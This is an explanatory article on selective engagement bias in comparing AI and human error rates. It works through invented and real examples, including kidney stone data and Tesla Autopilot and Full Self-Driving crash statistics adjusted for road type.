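# Selective engagement bias: comparing AI and human performance when the AI is used only some of the time

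## How choosing when to use an AI distorts its record

Selective engagement bias is an error in comparing an AI system with people. It arises when the AI is used only some of the time and the conditions that determine its use also affect how often things go wrong. An automated driving system accumulates a crash record only while it is running, and a program that reads X-rays is tested only on the images a doctor passes to it. A plain comparison of error rates makes the AI look better than it is if those miles or images are easier than the ones people handle alone, and worse if they are harder. Statisticians call the general problem confounding, and they developed most of the remedies in studies of surgery, job training and death rates, decades before robotaxis existed.

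An AI is *engaged* for a mile, a patient or a task when someone has switched it on or consulted it. Engagement is *selective* when it depends on conditions that also change the chance of a bad outcome. *Exposure* is the amount of activity during which bad outcomes could occur, such as miles driven or scans read. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a raw count of failures does not measure risk, because a system that covers more miles or serves more users has more chances to fail. Dividing the count by exposure corrects for this, but still ignores what kind of miles were driven.

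### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, users trust an AI driver mainly on highways, so 90% of its miles are highway miles, compared with 30% of human drivers' miles.

| Crashes per million miles (invented) | Highway | City | Highway share of miles | All miles pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 1.0 | 4.0 | 90% | 1.30 |
| Humans | 0.8 | 3.0 | 30% | 2.34 |

The AI does worse than people on both kinds of road, by 25% on highways and by a third in cities, yet it looks 44% safer when all the miles are pooled. Every figure in the table is correct, but the pooled comparison is misleading because city miles are about four times as dangerous for either driver, and people do most of their driving in cities while the AI does hardly any there.

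Standardisation removes this distortion by recomputing the overall rates as if the AI and human drivers had worked under the same mix of conditions. The analyst has to choose that mix, and could use either the AI's or the human drivers'. Under the AI's mix of 90% highway miles, the human rate falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.02 crashes per million miles. This recomputed human rate is a *matched benchmark*, and the AI's rate of 1.3 is 27% higher. Under the human mix, with 70% of miles in cities, the AI would have 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 4.0 = 3.1 crashes per million miles, 32% higher than the human rate of 2.34.

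### Which effect, for which decision

Both corrected figures are right, but they apply to different miles. The 27% figure, or 0.28 extra crashes per million miles, applies to the miles the AI drove. This is the *effect where used*, or the difference the AI makes when it is engaged. The 32% figure, or 0.76 extra crashes per million miles, applies to the miles people drove themselves.

The *effect everywhere* is the difference the AI would make if it were engaged on all occasions. It is the average of the effect where the AI is used and the effect where it is not, weighted by their shares of traffic. If the AI drives a tenth of all miles, the effect everywhere is 0.1 × 0.28 + 0.9 × 0.76, or about 0.71. *Introducing the CP-plot for Causal Inference with Observational Studies* (2026) gives the weighted average as a general rule, so the effect everywhere always lies between the other two effects.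 When the AI's share of traffic is small, the human-mix figure is a decent approximation of the effect everywhere.

A third quantity is the *effect of availability*, the difference made by giving people the AI and letting them choose when to use it. In the example, if drivers use the AI for a tenth of their miles and it adds 0.28 crashes per million miles on those, crashes over all miles rise by 0.028 per million, a little over 1%. This calculation assumes that having the AI changes nothing else. But people might drive further because driving is less tiring, or become careless when they drive themselves. Of the three effects, only the effect of availability includes such changes.

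Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues (2019), in *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, compared the effects of offering a programme and of following it in a simulated population modelled on a Belarusian trial that encouraged breastfeeding. Because they had written the simulation, they knew what each baby would have weighed at three months with and without the programme. Offering the programme to every mother raised the average weight by 98 grams. If every mother had followed it, the gain would have been 165 grams. The gain was 153 grams among mothers who followed it and would have been 185 grams among those who declined, because in this simulation the women with the most to gain were the least likely to take part. These figures are consistent with about 64% of the mothers accepting, since 64% of 153 is 98.

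A health authority can only make the offer, so it needs the 98. A mother who is following the programme cares about the 153. The programme's developers want the 165, and also the 185, which is the gain they could expect from a better promotion campaign. The decisions about an AI divide in the same way:

- A regulator who is deciding whether to let a system onto the market, with users free to switch it on and off, needs the effect of availability.
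- A hospital or a driver asking whether present use does good or harm needs the effect where used.
- Anyone who proposes that the AI should take over all the driving, or read all the scans, needs the effect everywhere.

*An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) notes that the useful figure for a partial expansion of AI use is the AI's effect on occasions that people now handle alone. Statisticians call the effect on occasions when the AI is used the "average treatment effect on the treated", and the effect across all occasions the "average treatment effect". The effect of making the AI available, whether or not people use it, corresponds to the "intention-to-treat effect" in trials that randomise the offer of treatment.

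### What a pooled rate is made of

The example rests on one piece of arithmetic. Call a group of miles, patients or tasks under similar conditions a *stratum*. Then:

pooled rate = sum over strata of (share of exposure in the stratum × rate in the stratum)

Two pooled rates can therefore differ because the stratum rates differ, which is a matter of performance, or because the shares differ, which is a matter of mix. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate the parts in 1955, and *Oxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* describes its two-part form:

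gap = sum of (difference in stratum rates × average share) + sum of (difference in shares × average stratum rate)

In the invented example, the gap between the AI's crash rate and the human rate is 1.30 − 2.34 = −1.04 crashes per million miles. The performance part is 0.2 × 0.6 for highways plus 1.0 × 0.4 for cities, or +0.52. The mix part is 0.6 × 0.9 for highways minus 0.6 × 3.5 for cities, or −1.56. The AI's worse driving therefore raises its rate by about half a crash per million miles, while its easier roads lower the rate by three times as much. Health researchers apply the same formula to national statistics. For instance, *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* uses it to find out how far mothers' ages account for differences in stillbirth rates.

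The +0.52 is halfway between the 0.28 at the AI's mix and the 0.76 at the human mix. Kitagawa also had a three-part version, with a separate term for the interaction between performance and mix. With humans as the baseline, the terms are 0.76 for performance, −1.32 for mix and −0.48 for the interaction. The interaction is negative because the AI does most of its driving on the roads where its disadvantage is smallest.

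### Simpson's paradox and the kidney stones

Sometimes a comparison favors one side in every stratum but the other side in the pooled figures, as in the invented example. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) traces the observation to Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903.

The classic real example comes from urology. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, followed 1,052 patients with kidney stones. Of these, 350 had open surgery and 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation to remove the stones through a small incision. Treatment counted as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm three months later. Keyhole surgery succeeded in 83% of patients and open surgery in 78%. In 1994 Steven Julious and Mark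 Mullee used these data in the *British Medical Journal* to explain the paradox, which appears when the patients are divided by stone size.

| Successful treatments | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stones under 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Stones of 2 cm or more | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than keyhole surgery on both small and large stones, but worse overall because doctors used it mostly for the hard cases. Bonovas and Piovani report that 77% of patients with large stones had open surgery, while 76% of those with small stones had keyhole surgery. Standardising both treatments to the whole group of 700 patients, 51% of whom had small stones, gives success rates of about 83% for open surgery and 78% for keyhole surgery, almost exactly the reverse of the raw rates.

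Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) show in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* why a hospital should not expect 83% success if it gives every patient the keyhole operation. The added patients would include more people with large stones, so on the standardised figures the hospital should expect about 78%. A transport authority would make a worse version of the same mistake if it used the invented AI's 1.3 as a forecast for city traffic.

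A treatment's true effect cannot be positive in every subgroup but negative overall. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that the effect on a whole population is the average of the effects in its subgroups, weighted by their size, so if every subgroup effect is positive, the average is too. Simpson's paradox can occur only when the two sides of a comparison weight the subgroups differently. Selective engagement creates this difference by giving the AI a different mix of cases from the humans.

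### Confounders, known and unknown

Road type in the invented example and stone size in the real one are *confounders*, conditions that affect both whether the AI (or the treatment) is used and how things turn out. If drivers switched the AI on more often on Tuesdays, but Tuesdays were no more dangerous than other days, the day of the week would not distort the comparison, because it would affect only the use of the AI. A confounder can also be a feature of a group of cases, such as the hospital where patients are treated. Bonovas and Piovani cite data from eight Dutch hospitals, where patients who received preventive antibiotics had fewer urinary infections overall (3.3% against 4.6%) but more of them within both the low-infection and the high-infection hospitals. The overall figures favored the antibiotics because the low-infection hospitals gave them to 61% of patients, while the others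 gave them to 10%.

Splitting the data by one confounder doesn't correct for others. The essay *Confounding*, on the website of the computer scientist Léon Bottou, gives the example of whether an experienced surgeon was available, which could easily have influenced the choice of operation and surely affected the result. The hospitals didn't record this, so nobody can tell whether accounting for it would have reversed the conclusion again. The same essay explains that any standardised figure relies on the success of a procedure, given the patient's condition, staying the same when the policy for choosing procedures changes. For the AI driver, this means assuming that its city rate would still be 4.0 once it drove most of its miles in cities. That is optimistic if users have so far let it drive only on wide, quiet avenues.

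*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) tested how well adjustment works in practice. In December 2022, Microsoft released a Windows feature in two ways at once. Some users chose to switch it on, and in a separate sample of devices the company switched it on at random. The random sample provided the true effect. For both outcomes studied, the unadjusted gap between adopters and non-adopters differed meaningfully from that effect. Adjusting for hardware and patterns of use removed the whole error for a general measure of performance, but not for the outcome that the feature was meant to change. For that outcome, the best adjusted estimates were that the feature cut its probability by 54%, when the true cut was 43%.

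That failure was hard to detect from within the analysis. A standard test checks whether a plausible hidden confounder could reduce the effect to zero, and the estimate passed easily because the effect was so large. The recorded characteristics explained almost none of the variation in the outcome, which was a better warning sign. An adjusted comparison may well get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong, and people often argue about the size of effects when they discuss AI systems.

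### Where there is no record to adjust

Adjustment also needs *overlap*, meaning that both AI and human records exist under each condition being compared. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) calls this positivity and requires that every case have some chance of being assigned to either group.

Suppose the invented AI's maker forbids its use on snow, so only humans have a crash rate there. Analysts can still estimate the effect where used, because it requires human data only for the conditions in which the AI drove. Young and Dillon note that conditions with only untreated cases pose no problem for this effect, so analysts can leave the snowy miles out of the human benchmark. The effect everywhere also depends on the AI's crash rate on snow. Reweighting can't supply that rate, and any figure for it is an extrapolation from dry roads, whatever method produced it. Analysts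 can restrict the comparison to conditions where both sides have records, but then they have estimated an effect for those conditions only.

Thin overlap is almost as much of a problem. If the invented AI has driven 10 million miles, a million of them were in cities, and its city rate of 4.0 is based on four crashes. By the usual statistical reckoning, four crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 10. Standardising to the human mix puts 70% of the weight on that rate, so the standardised rate of 3.1 could be anywhere from about 1 to 7, a range that includes the human rate of 2.34. The matched benchmark is much less affected because it relies on highway miles, which the AI has in abundance.

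### Who does the selecting

The user usually decides when to use the AI. A driver turns the system on when the road is clear and dull and leaves it off in roadworks, and a doctor consults the software on only some scans. People who opt in also differ from those who don't. In the Windows data, 4.5% of devices had the feature on by choice, and their owners used them longer and more intensively than other owners used theirs.

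The maker also selects, by setting the *operating domain*, meaning the roads, weather, cases or tasks for which it allows the system to be used. This selection is blunter than a driver's habits but in one respect easier to handle, because the rules are often public and an analyst can apply them to the human data too. Lin and colleagues observe that companies testing automated cars in California choose different vehicles, routes and testing strategies, so their disengagement rates reflect those choices as well as the technology.

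Some systems do part of the selecting themselves, like medical software that returns a case to the doctor when its confidence is low.

Finally, the user can select again by taking over in the middle of a mile, often because something looks wrong. This selection is the hardest to correct for. If the driver takes over and avoids a crash, the AI's record shows an uneventful mile. If the driver crashes anyway, the crash may count as human driving, unless whoever compiles the figures also counts crashes against the system in the first seconds after it goes off. Matching on road type doesn't help, because the driver is on the same road just before the danger appears.

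Selective use probably makes the AI look better than it is when cautious drivers use it on highways, but it can make the AI look worse when people turn to it because they are stuck. A doctor may want a second opinion on a scan that puzzles them, and a programmer may hand over a bug after spending an afternoon on it. Open surgery was in the same position because it was used for more of the large kidney stones. If the two names in the invented table are swapped, the AI has fewer crashes on both kinds of road (0.8 and 3.0 against 1.0 and 4.0), but its pooled rate looks 80% worse than the human one because it does 70% of its driving in cities. The direction of the bias is often not obvious in advance. Young and Dillon expected heavy users to run into more performance problems because they used their machines more, but thought they might also run into fewer because they knew what they were doing.

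### Driver assistance and driverless cars

In cars, who chooses when to use the automation depends mostly on its level. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and Levels 2 and 4 matter most for crash statistics. At Level 2, *driver assistance*, the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises constantly and must be ready to step in. At Level 4, a *driverless* car does all the driving within its operating domain and stops safely if it cannot continue, without relying on a human to take over.

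A Level 2 crash rate therefore measures the system and the person supervising it together. The natural comparison is with similar drivers in similar cars without the system, but drivers choose when to switch the system on and when to take over, and both choices affect the data. Adjusting for road type, as analysts have done with Tesla's Autopilot, partly corrects for the choice to switch it on. A Level 4 car has no driver to choose the easy stretches or take over at the last moment. Selection comes mainly from the company, which decides where, when and in what weather the cars operate, and to a lesser degree from passengers, who decide which trips to book. Because people drive the same streets, it is at least possible to compare the cars with human drivers under matched conditions.

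American crash data mix the two kinds of system when they are collected, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Standing General Order requires companies to report qualifying crashes for both. The reports don't include the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. That mileage is often available only to the company that builds or runs the system, as Lin and colleagues say of exposure data in general.

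## Tesla's Autopilot crash reports, adjusted for road type

In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly safety reports that gave the average number of miles its cars covered between crashes with Autopilot on and with it off. Autopilot is a Level 2 driver assistance system that Tesla recommends only for highways (Nedelea, 2025, *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More*), so most Autopilot miles come from roads where crashes are relatively rare. Tesla now bases its safety claims mainly on Full Self-Driving, a newer system for all kinds of road, and the Autopilot reports are largely of historical interest. But an outside researcher, Noah Goodall, redid the comparison, adjusting for road type, and published enough of the inputs for others to test the result.

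### What Tesla reported and concluded

Tesla's first report covered the third quarter of 2018. According to Fox Business' *Tesla Autopilot drives better than humans, company stats reveal*, Tesla reported one "accident or crash-like event" for every 3.34 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 1.92 million without. That count included near misses. Later reports counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed, and they split the driving without Autopilot by whether "active safety features", such as automatic emergency braking, were on. Electrek (2021) published the figures from the last report to use this split, which covered the first quarter of 2021.

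| First quarter of 2021 | Miles per crash | Crashes per 100 million miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot engaged | 4.19 million | 23.9 |
| Active safety features only | 2.05 million | 48.8 |
| Neither | 978,000 | 102.2 |
| US average | 484,000 | 206.6 |

Tesla drew strong conclusions from such numbers. In notes on method reproduced in InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021*, the company said it was confident that its statistics "unquestionably show the benefits of Autopilot". InsideEVs also reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said of the early 2021 figures that a car on Autopilot was approaching a tenth of the average vehicle's chance of an accident. In *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), first posted in December 2023, Tesla called its safety metrics "emphatically stronger" with Autopilot engaged and said customers are far safer for having the choice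 of when to engage it. That last claim is about the effect of having Autopilot available, which a comparison of miles driven with and without it engaged cannot measure.

The comparison with the US average fails even before adjusting for road type, because the national figure comes from police reports, which include many collisions too light to set off an airbag. Teslas driven without Autopilot are a much better comparison group, because Tesla counts their crashes with the same sensors and the same threshold. Tesla also counted a crash against Autopilot if the system had switched off within five seconds before impact, so the count includes some crashes in which the driver took over at the last moment. But Tesla published only miles per crash, not the number of crashes or the total mileage, and it did not break either down by road type.

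### Goodall's adjustment, step by step

In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) compared driving on Autopilot with driving that used only active safety features. These features stay on unless the driver turns them off, so Goodall treated this second group as ordinary manual driving. Adjusting for road type requires data on where each kind of driving took place and how much more dangerous some roads are than others.

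To estimate how much driving took place on each type of road, Goodall used a 2018 study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had recorded ordinary trips in 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more accounted for 93% of the miles driven on Autopilot but only 30% of the miles driven without it. To compare crash rates by road type, Goodall used the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), which filmed about 3,500 Americans driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. After he reweighted the drivers by age to match American licence holders, the rate of severe or police-reportable crashes was 386 per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 elsewhere, or 2.01 times as high.

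The ratio makes it possible to split a pooled rate into two rates that nobody published:

pooled rate = freeway rate × (freeway share + 2.01 × non-freeway share)

For Autopilot in the first quarter of 2021, the term in brackets is 0.93 + 2.01 × 0.07, or 1.07. Dividing 23.9 by 1.07 gives a freeway rate of 22.3, and multiplying that by 2.01 gives a non-freeway rate of 44.9. For manual driving, the term is 0.30 + 2.01 × 0.70, or 1.71, which gives a freeway rate of 28.6 and a non-freeway rate of 57.5. Goodall then standardised both groups to the mix of roads in SHRP 2, with 28% of miles on freeways.

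| Crashes per 100 million miles, first quarter of 2021 | Autopilot | Active safety features only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported by Tesla | 23.9 | 48.8 |
| Implied freeway rate | 22.3 | 28.6 |
| Implied non-freeway rate | 44.9 | 57.5 |
| Standardised to 28% freeway | 38.6 | 49.5 |

(The rounded inputs give 49.4 for the last figure, but Goodall's figure is 49.5.) The adjustment hardly changes the manual rate, because the mix of roads in manual driving was already close to the SHRP 2 mix. It raises Autopilot's rate by more than 60% and reduces Autopilot's advantage for the quarter from 51% to 22%.

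Adjusting for road type reduces Autopilot's average advantage over the 11 quarters from mid-2018 to early 2021 from 43% to 10%. The adjusted quarterly figures range from 9% worse than manual driving at the end of 2019 to 32% better at the start of 2020. Averaging Goodall's adjusted figures by period gives an advantage of about 2% up to the end of 2019 and 19% afterwards. Better software or emptier roads during the pandemic could explain the change. Without crash counts, nobody can calculate how much of the variation is due to chance.

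The 10% average advantage is easier to defend for the roads where people used Autopilot than for the standardised mix. Because Goodall applied one ratio to both groups, the percentage difference is the same at any mix of roads. At Autopilot's own mix, the matched benchmark for early 2021 is 0.93 × 28.6 + 0.07 × 57.5, or 30.6 crashes per 100 million miles, and Autopilot's actual 23.9 is again 22% lower. That calculation relies on the ratio of 2.01 only for human drivers. The standardised 38.6, by contrast, puts 72% of its weight on an assumed Autopilot rate for ordinary streets. If Autopilot crashed five times as often off freeways as on them, the comparison at its own mix would still give a 10% average advantage, but at the SHRP 2 mix its crash rate would be about 70% higher than that of manual driving. The adjustment therefore provides very little evidence about Autopilot's effect beyond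 the mix of roads where people used it.

Goodall also adjusted for age. A survey of 424 Tesla owners found them concentrated between 50 and 70, with few under 40, and the youngest drivers crash most. Adjusting Tesla's reported crash rates to match the ages of American licence holders raises them by about 11%. The adjustment is the same for driving with and without Autopilot, so it weakens Tesla's comparison with the US average but doesn't change the comparison between the two kinds of Tesla driving.

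### The ratio depends on what counts as a crash

Much of the result rests on the 2.01. Over the 11 quarters Autopilot's raw crash rate averaged 0.566 times the manual one. If k stands for the number of crashes per mile off freeways for each one on them, the adjusted comparison is:

Autopilot rate ÷ manual rate = 0.566 × (0.30 + 0.70k) ÷ (0.93 + 0.07k)

At k = 1, where all roads are equally dangerous, Autopilot's advantage is the raw 43%. The advantage disappears when k reaches about 2.3, and above that Autopilot performs worse.

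SHRP 2 gives several possible values for k because its analysts graded crashes by severity. Tesla's newer reports give another. Tesla now estimates national highway and non-highway crash rates from the split among its own manually driven cars, and the baseline it published in November 2025 implies a ratio of 2.97 for major collisions. The last column of the table below is a new calculation from Goodall's inputs and was not part of the 2023 paper.

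| Crashes counted | Freeway rate | Non-freeway rate | Ratio (k) | Autopilot against manual driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airbag deployments (SHRP 2) | 29 | 26 | 0.90 | 47% better |
| All severe crashes (SHRP 2) | 160 | 293 | 1.83 | 15% better |
| Severe and police-reportable (Goodall's choice) | 386 | 776 | 2.01 | 10% better |
| Major collisions (Tesla's 2025 baseline) | | | 2.97 | 18% worse |
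| All crashes, including minor (SHRP 2) | 955 | 3,231 | 3.38 | 30% worse |

The SHRP 2 ratio rises as the definition of a crash widens, because low-speed city collisions outnumber all other crashes once the definition includes them. The choice of definition therefore also determines the size of the correction for road type. Switching from the airbag ratio to Tesla's own ratio changes the result by 65 percentage points, compared with 33 for switching from the raw figures to Goodall's adjusted ones.

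The right k depends on which crashes Tesla was counting, and that isn't obvious. Tesla wrote that its threshold catches nearly any crash at about 12 mph or above. Goodall took the severe and police-reportable classes together as the nearest match. An earlier draft of the same work, *A Methodology for Normalizing Safety Statistics of Partially Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021), advised against using airbag deployments alone, because Tesla also counts crashes that activate other restraints.

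The overall crash rates suggest the opposite. Per 100 million miles, manually driven Teslas averaged 49 crashes, while SHRP 2 drivers had 27 airbag deployments, 257 severe crashes and 668 crashes in the combined class that Goodall used. Teslas should crash less often than the SHRP 2 sample because they are newer, have automatic braking and have older drivers, but probably not 14 times less often. Tesla's count seems closer to a count of airbag deployments than to one of police-reportable crashes.

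The airbag ratio is the least reliable in the table. A rate of 27 per 100 million over SHRP 2's 35 million weighted miles amounts to roughly nine crashes, about three of them on freeways. If two of those three had happened on other roads, the ratio would have been about 3. Tesla's 2.97 is probably the best single estimate available, because it comes from a far larger record, with cars of the same make and a similar threshold. However, it describes a later fleet and uses Tesla's own definition of a highway. The MIT usage shares treat every 55 mph road as a freeway, so if ordinary 55 mph roads are more dangerous than freeways, the ratio that fits those shares should be somewhat lower. A k between 2 and 3 seems reasonable, and as k rises over that range, Autopilot goes from 10% better than manual driving to 19% worse.

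### An earlier adjustment that used fatalities

Brad Templeton, a writer who owns a Tesla, had already tried a similar correction in the Forbes article *Teslas probably aren't safer when on Autopilot, so do they need driver monitoring?* (Templeton, 2020). He took Tesla's figures for the end of 2019 and assumed, using shares from the MIT researcher Brian Reimer, that 94% of Autopilot miles and 40% of manual miles were on freeways. He couldn't find a good ratio of off-freeway to freeway rates for all crashes, so he used the one for deaths, which are about three times as frequent per mile off freeways. On those assumptions, manual drivers went about 30% further between crashes than drivers using Autopilot.

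Three months later Templeton (2020), in *New Chart of Tesla Autopilot Safety record*, repeated the comparison for the third quarter of 2020 and found manual driving only 4% better, which he treats as a tie. Goodall's method makes Autopilot 16% better for the same quarter. The results differ because the two methods use different ratios. With Templeton's road shares, Autopilot is 14% better over the 11 quarters at Goodall's ratio of 2.01 but 11% worse at a ratio of 3. Templeton also tried a ratio of 2.3, which put Autopilot slightly behind until early 2020 and 15–20% ahead after that.

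Goodall objected that deaths are a poor guide to crashes, because higher speeds make freeway crashes more severe. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't favour Autopilot. If a freeway crash is more likely to kill, deaths overstate how often cars crash on freeways, and the ratio for crashes should be higher than 3. Templeton made the same point in reply to a reader. The SHRP 2 ratio for all crashes, 3.38, is consistent with this reasoning, though the lower ratios for serious crashes are not.

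### Other assumptions

The usage shares come from 25 Teslas and three other cars that had covered 323,384 miles by early 2018, many of them around Boston. That was before Tesla's first safety report, and drivers may have changed their habits since. The MIT researchers never formally published the study, and it later disappeared from the web, apparently because of a dispute over its findings on driver attention. One of the researchers confirmed to Goodall that the mileages were accurate.

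Goodall checked Autopilot's 93% freeway share against studies of other cars. Drivers of a Cadillac with General Motors' Super Cruise drove 99% of their Super Cruise miles on freeways, but this is weak support because the system works only on mapped freeways. A study of Volvo and Range Rover drivers, whose systems had no such limit, found freeway shares between 81% and 93%. If Autopilot's share had been 81%, its average advantage at Goodall's ratio would be 19% instead of 10%. An error of that size in the usage data matters, but less than the choice of k.

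The adjustment also treats all freeway miles as equally risky, whoever is driving. Goodall points out that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave the freeway, both of which carry extra risk. Some safety features don't work in rain or snow, so the miles driven with them may be disproportionately in clear weather. Both patterns would make Autopilot look safer than it is, even after a perfect correction for road type. Congestion could also bias the comparison if Tesla owners use one mode more than the other in rush-hour traffic, but the direction of that bias is harder to guess.

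### Tesla's revision of the manual driving figures

These calculations all use the figures Tesla first published. Tesla dropped the separate figure for active safety features from the second quarter of 2021, then stopped reporting for about a year. In January 2023 it resumed with two groups, "using Autopilot technology" and "not using Autopilot technology", and replaced its past figures. According to Not Tesla App's *With an attentive driver, Tesla's Autopilot is 10x safer*, Tesla explained that it had found events with no restraint deployment, crashes counted more than once, and invalid or duplicated mileage records.

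Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, compared the new numbers with the old ones, which he recovered from the Internet Archive. The revision lowered Autopilot's crash rate by only 3.6% on average. The new manual group combined two old groups, so its crash rate should have fallen between theirs, closer to that of the larger group. Instead, it closely followed the old rate for driving with no active safety features, and in eight of the 11 quarters it was higher than both old rates.

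That would make sense if Tesla drivers rarely had active safety features on, but the evidence suggests they usually do. Tesla's automatic emergency braking turns on by default at the start of every drive. A 2016 survey of cars of various makes at service departments found that 93% of 659 frontal crash prevention systems were switched on. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports more recent Tesla figures, which put only 214 million miles in the group without active safety, while Tesla says its manually driven American cars cover over 30 billion miles a year.

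To show how strange the revision was, Goodall calculated the mileage it implied for the first quarter of 2020. Cars would have had to travel about 6.3 times as far without active safety features as with them. This figure may be wrong. The note gives the old active-safety rate as 44.1 for the first quarter of 2020 and 50.3 for the second, but Goodall's 2023 paper has them the other way round, and a year-on-year comparison by InsideEVs fits the paper's order. If the old figures are swapped in the note but the revised ones are not, the multiple falls to about 1.2. The revision is still puzzling without that quarter, because the revised rate for the first quarter of 2021 implies that active-safety driving made up about 1% of manual miles.

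Goodall considered several explanations for Tesla's revised numbers. Tesla might have counted driving as "with active safety features" only when every feature was running, but that is impossible, because one feature works only below 10 mph and another only above 40. Tesla might have used some other, undescribed threshold. Or it might have left out part of the active-safety driving when it merged the groups, which Goodall thought would be the simplest way to produce the new numbers. A less suspicious possibility is that the duplicated mileage had made the active-safety group look safer than it was. But to raise that group's average from 49 to the revised 71, Tesla would have had to delete about a third of the group's miles. Goodall, who declares paid work as an expert witness for plaintiffs suing Tesla, asks for clarification and does not allege manipulation.

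The revision makes Autopilot look much better. Its raw advantage over manual driving grows from 51% to 79% for the first quarter of 2021, and from 43% to 62% over the same 11 quarters as before. Applying Goodall's road adjustment to the revised figures leaves Autopilot 40% better, or 21% better with Tesla's ratio of 2.97. After adjusting for road type, then, Autopilot looks clearly safer if the revised manual figures are right and roughly equal if the original ones are. Tesla could settle much of this by publishing each group's crashes and mileage by road type. Templeton says he asked the company for these data several times and it declined.

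## Tesla's Full Self-Driving figures and the crashes that follow a takeover

Tesla's newer safety page covers Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, its Level 2 system for city streets and highways. Unlike the old Autopilot reports, it separates highway miles from other miles, so readers don't have to estimate the split using ratios from other sources. But drivers still choose when to switch FSD on and can switch it off a few seconds before a crash, and adjusting for road type doesn't correct for either choice.

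### Tesla's case

Tesla compares FSD with its own cars driven manually and calls this "the most direct and statistically valid comparison setup". The comparison has considerable merit because both groups of cars again share the same sensors and collision threshold. A "major" collision is one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint.

IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a Chinese news report of 30 July, gives Tesla's latest North American figures. Tesla reported one major collision per 5.5 million miles with FSD and one per 2.2 million miles of manual driving with active safety features, a ratio of 2.5. For minor collisions, it reported one per 1.6 million miles and one per 717,000 miles, respectively. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Drive Tesla Canada reported that Tesla's February figures were based on 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion FSD miles and more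 than 16,000 in 35 billion manual miles.

Tesla has also released crash and mileage figures for each type of road, which Goodall and Templeton lacked. The figures are in Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, named after the exemption under which the company seeks approval for FSD in Europe. The table covers North America from January to October 2025, with FSD running on Tesla's Hardware 4 computer. Arterials are main through roads, collectors are busier town streets, and local roads mostly serve individual addresses.

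| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD major collisions per million miles | Manual major collisions per million miles | FSD against manual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |
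| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | 61% lower |

The bottom row is a new calculation from Tesla's counts. With all roads pooled, manual driving has 2.5 times FSD's crash rate. Weighting the manual rates by FSD's mix of roads gives a matched benchmark of 0.39 major collisions per million miles, which reduces the ratio to 2.0. Weighting FSD's rates by the manual mix gives a ratio of 1.9. Since FSD drove about 7% of the miles in the table, 1.9 is also roughly the ratio for all of those miles, provided FSD's rates would hold on the miles that people now drive themselves.

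This is much better evidence than the Autopilot reports. FSD has the lower rate in all four classes, and each class has enough crashes to make the direction fairly secure. The trend over time also supports Tesla's case. Between 2024 and 2025, FSD's mileage grew about 4.5 times and a larger share of it was off the highway, yet its major collision rate on urban collectors fell from 0.672 to 0.383 per million miles. If FSD's whole advantage came from drivers reserving it for the easiest streets, wider use would probably have raised that rate. The highway rate rose by 17%, but the 2024 figure came from only 29 crashes, and a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

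### Errors in the "US average"

Tesla's most heavily advertised claims compare FSD with the average American vehicle. In November 2025 the company claimed "7x fewer major collisions". Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that someone deciding whether to turn FSD on needs to compare it with the same kind of car with FSD off. He used Tesla's figures for miles per major collision: 8.9 million with FSD, 5 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, and 1.5 million for the US average. FSD therefore drives 5.9 times as many miles per major collision as the US average, but only about 1.8 times as many as a manually driven Tesla with those safety features.

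These are evidently highway figures, since 1.5 million is Tesla's US average for highways. The two highway rates on the later dashboard also differ by a factor of 1.8. Changing the baseline therefore removes most of the advertised advantage, even without accounting for which miles the drivers chose.

Several errors in the US average have nothing to do with selective engagement. The largest is that Tesla compares airbag crashes in its own cars with a national rate drawn from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. Cars often need towing after crashes too mild to set off an airbag. A Reuters investigation of May 2026, reprinted by Carrier Management, found that the federal data also record which crashes set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes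 on both sides. Tesla claimed at the time that its cars travelled ten times as far between crashes with FSD or Autopilot on, but Benedetti's figure was about three times.

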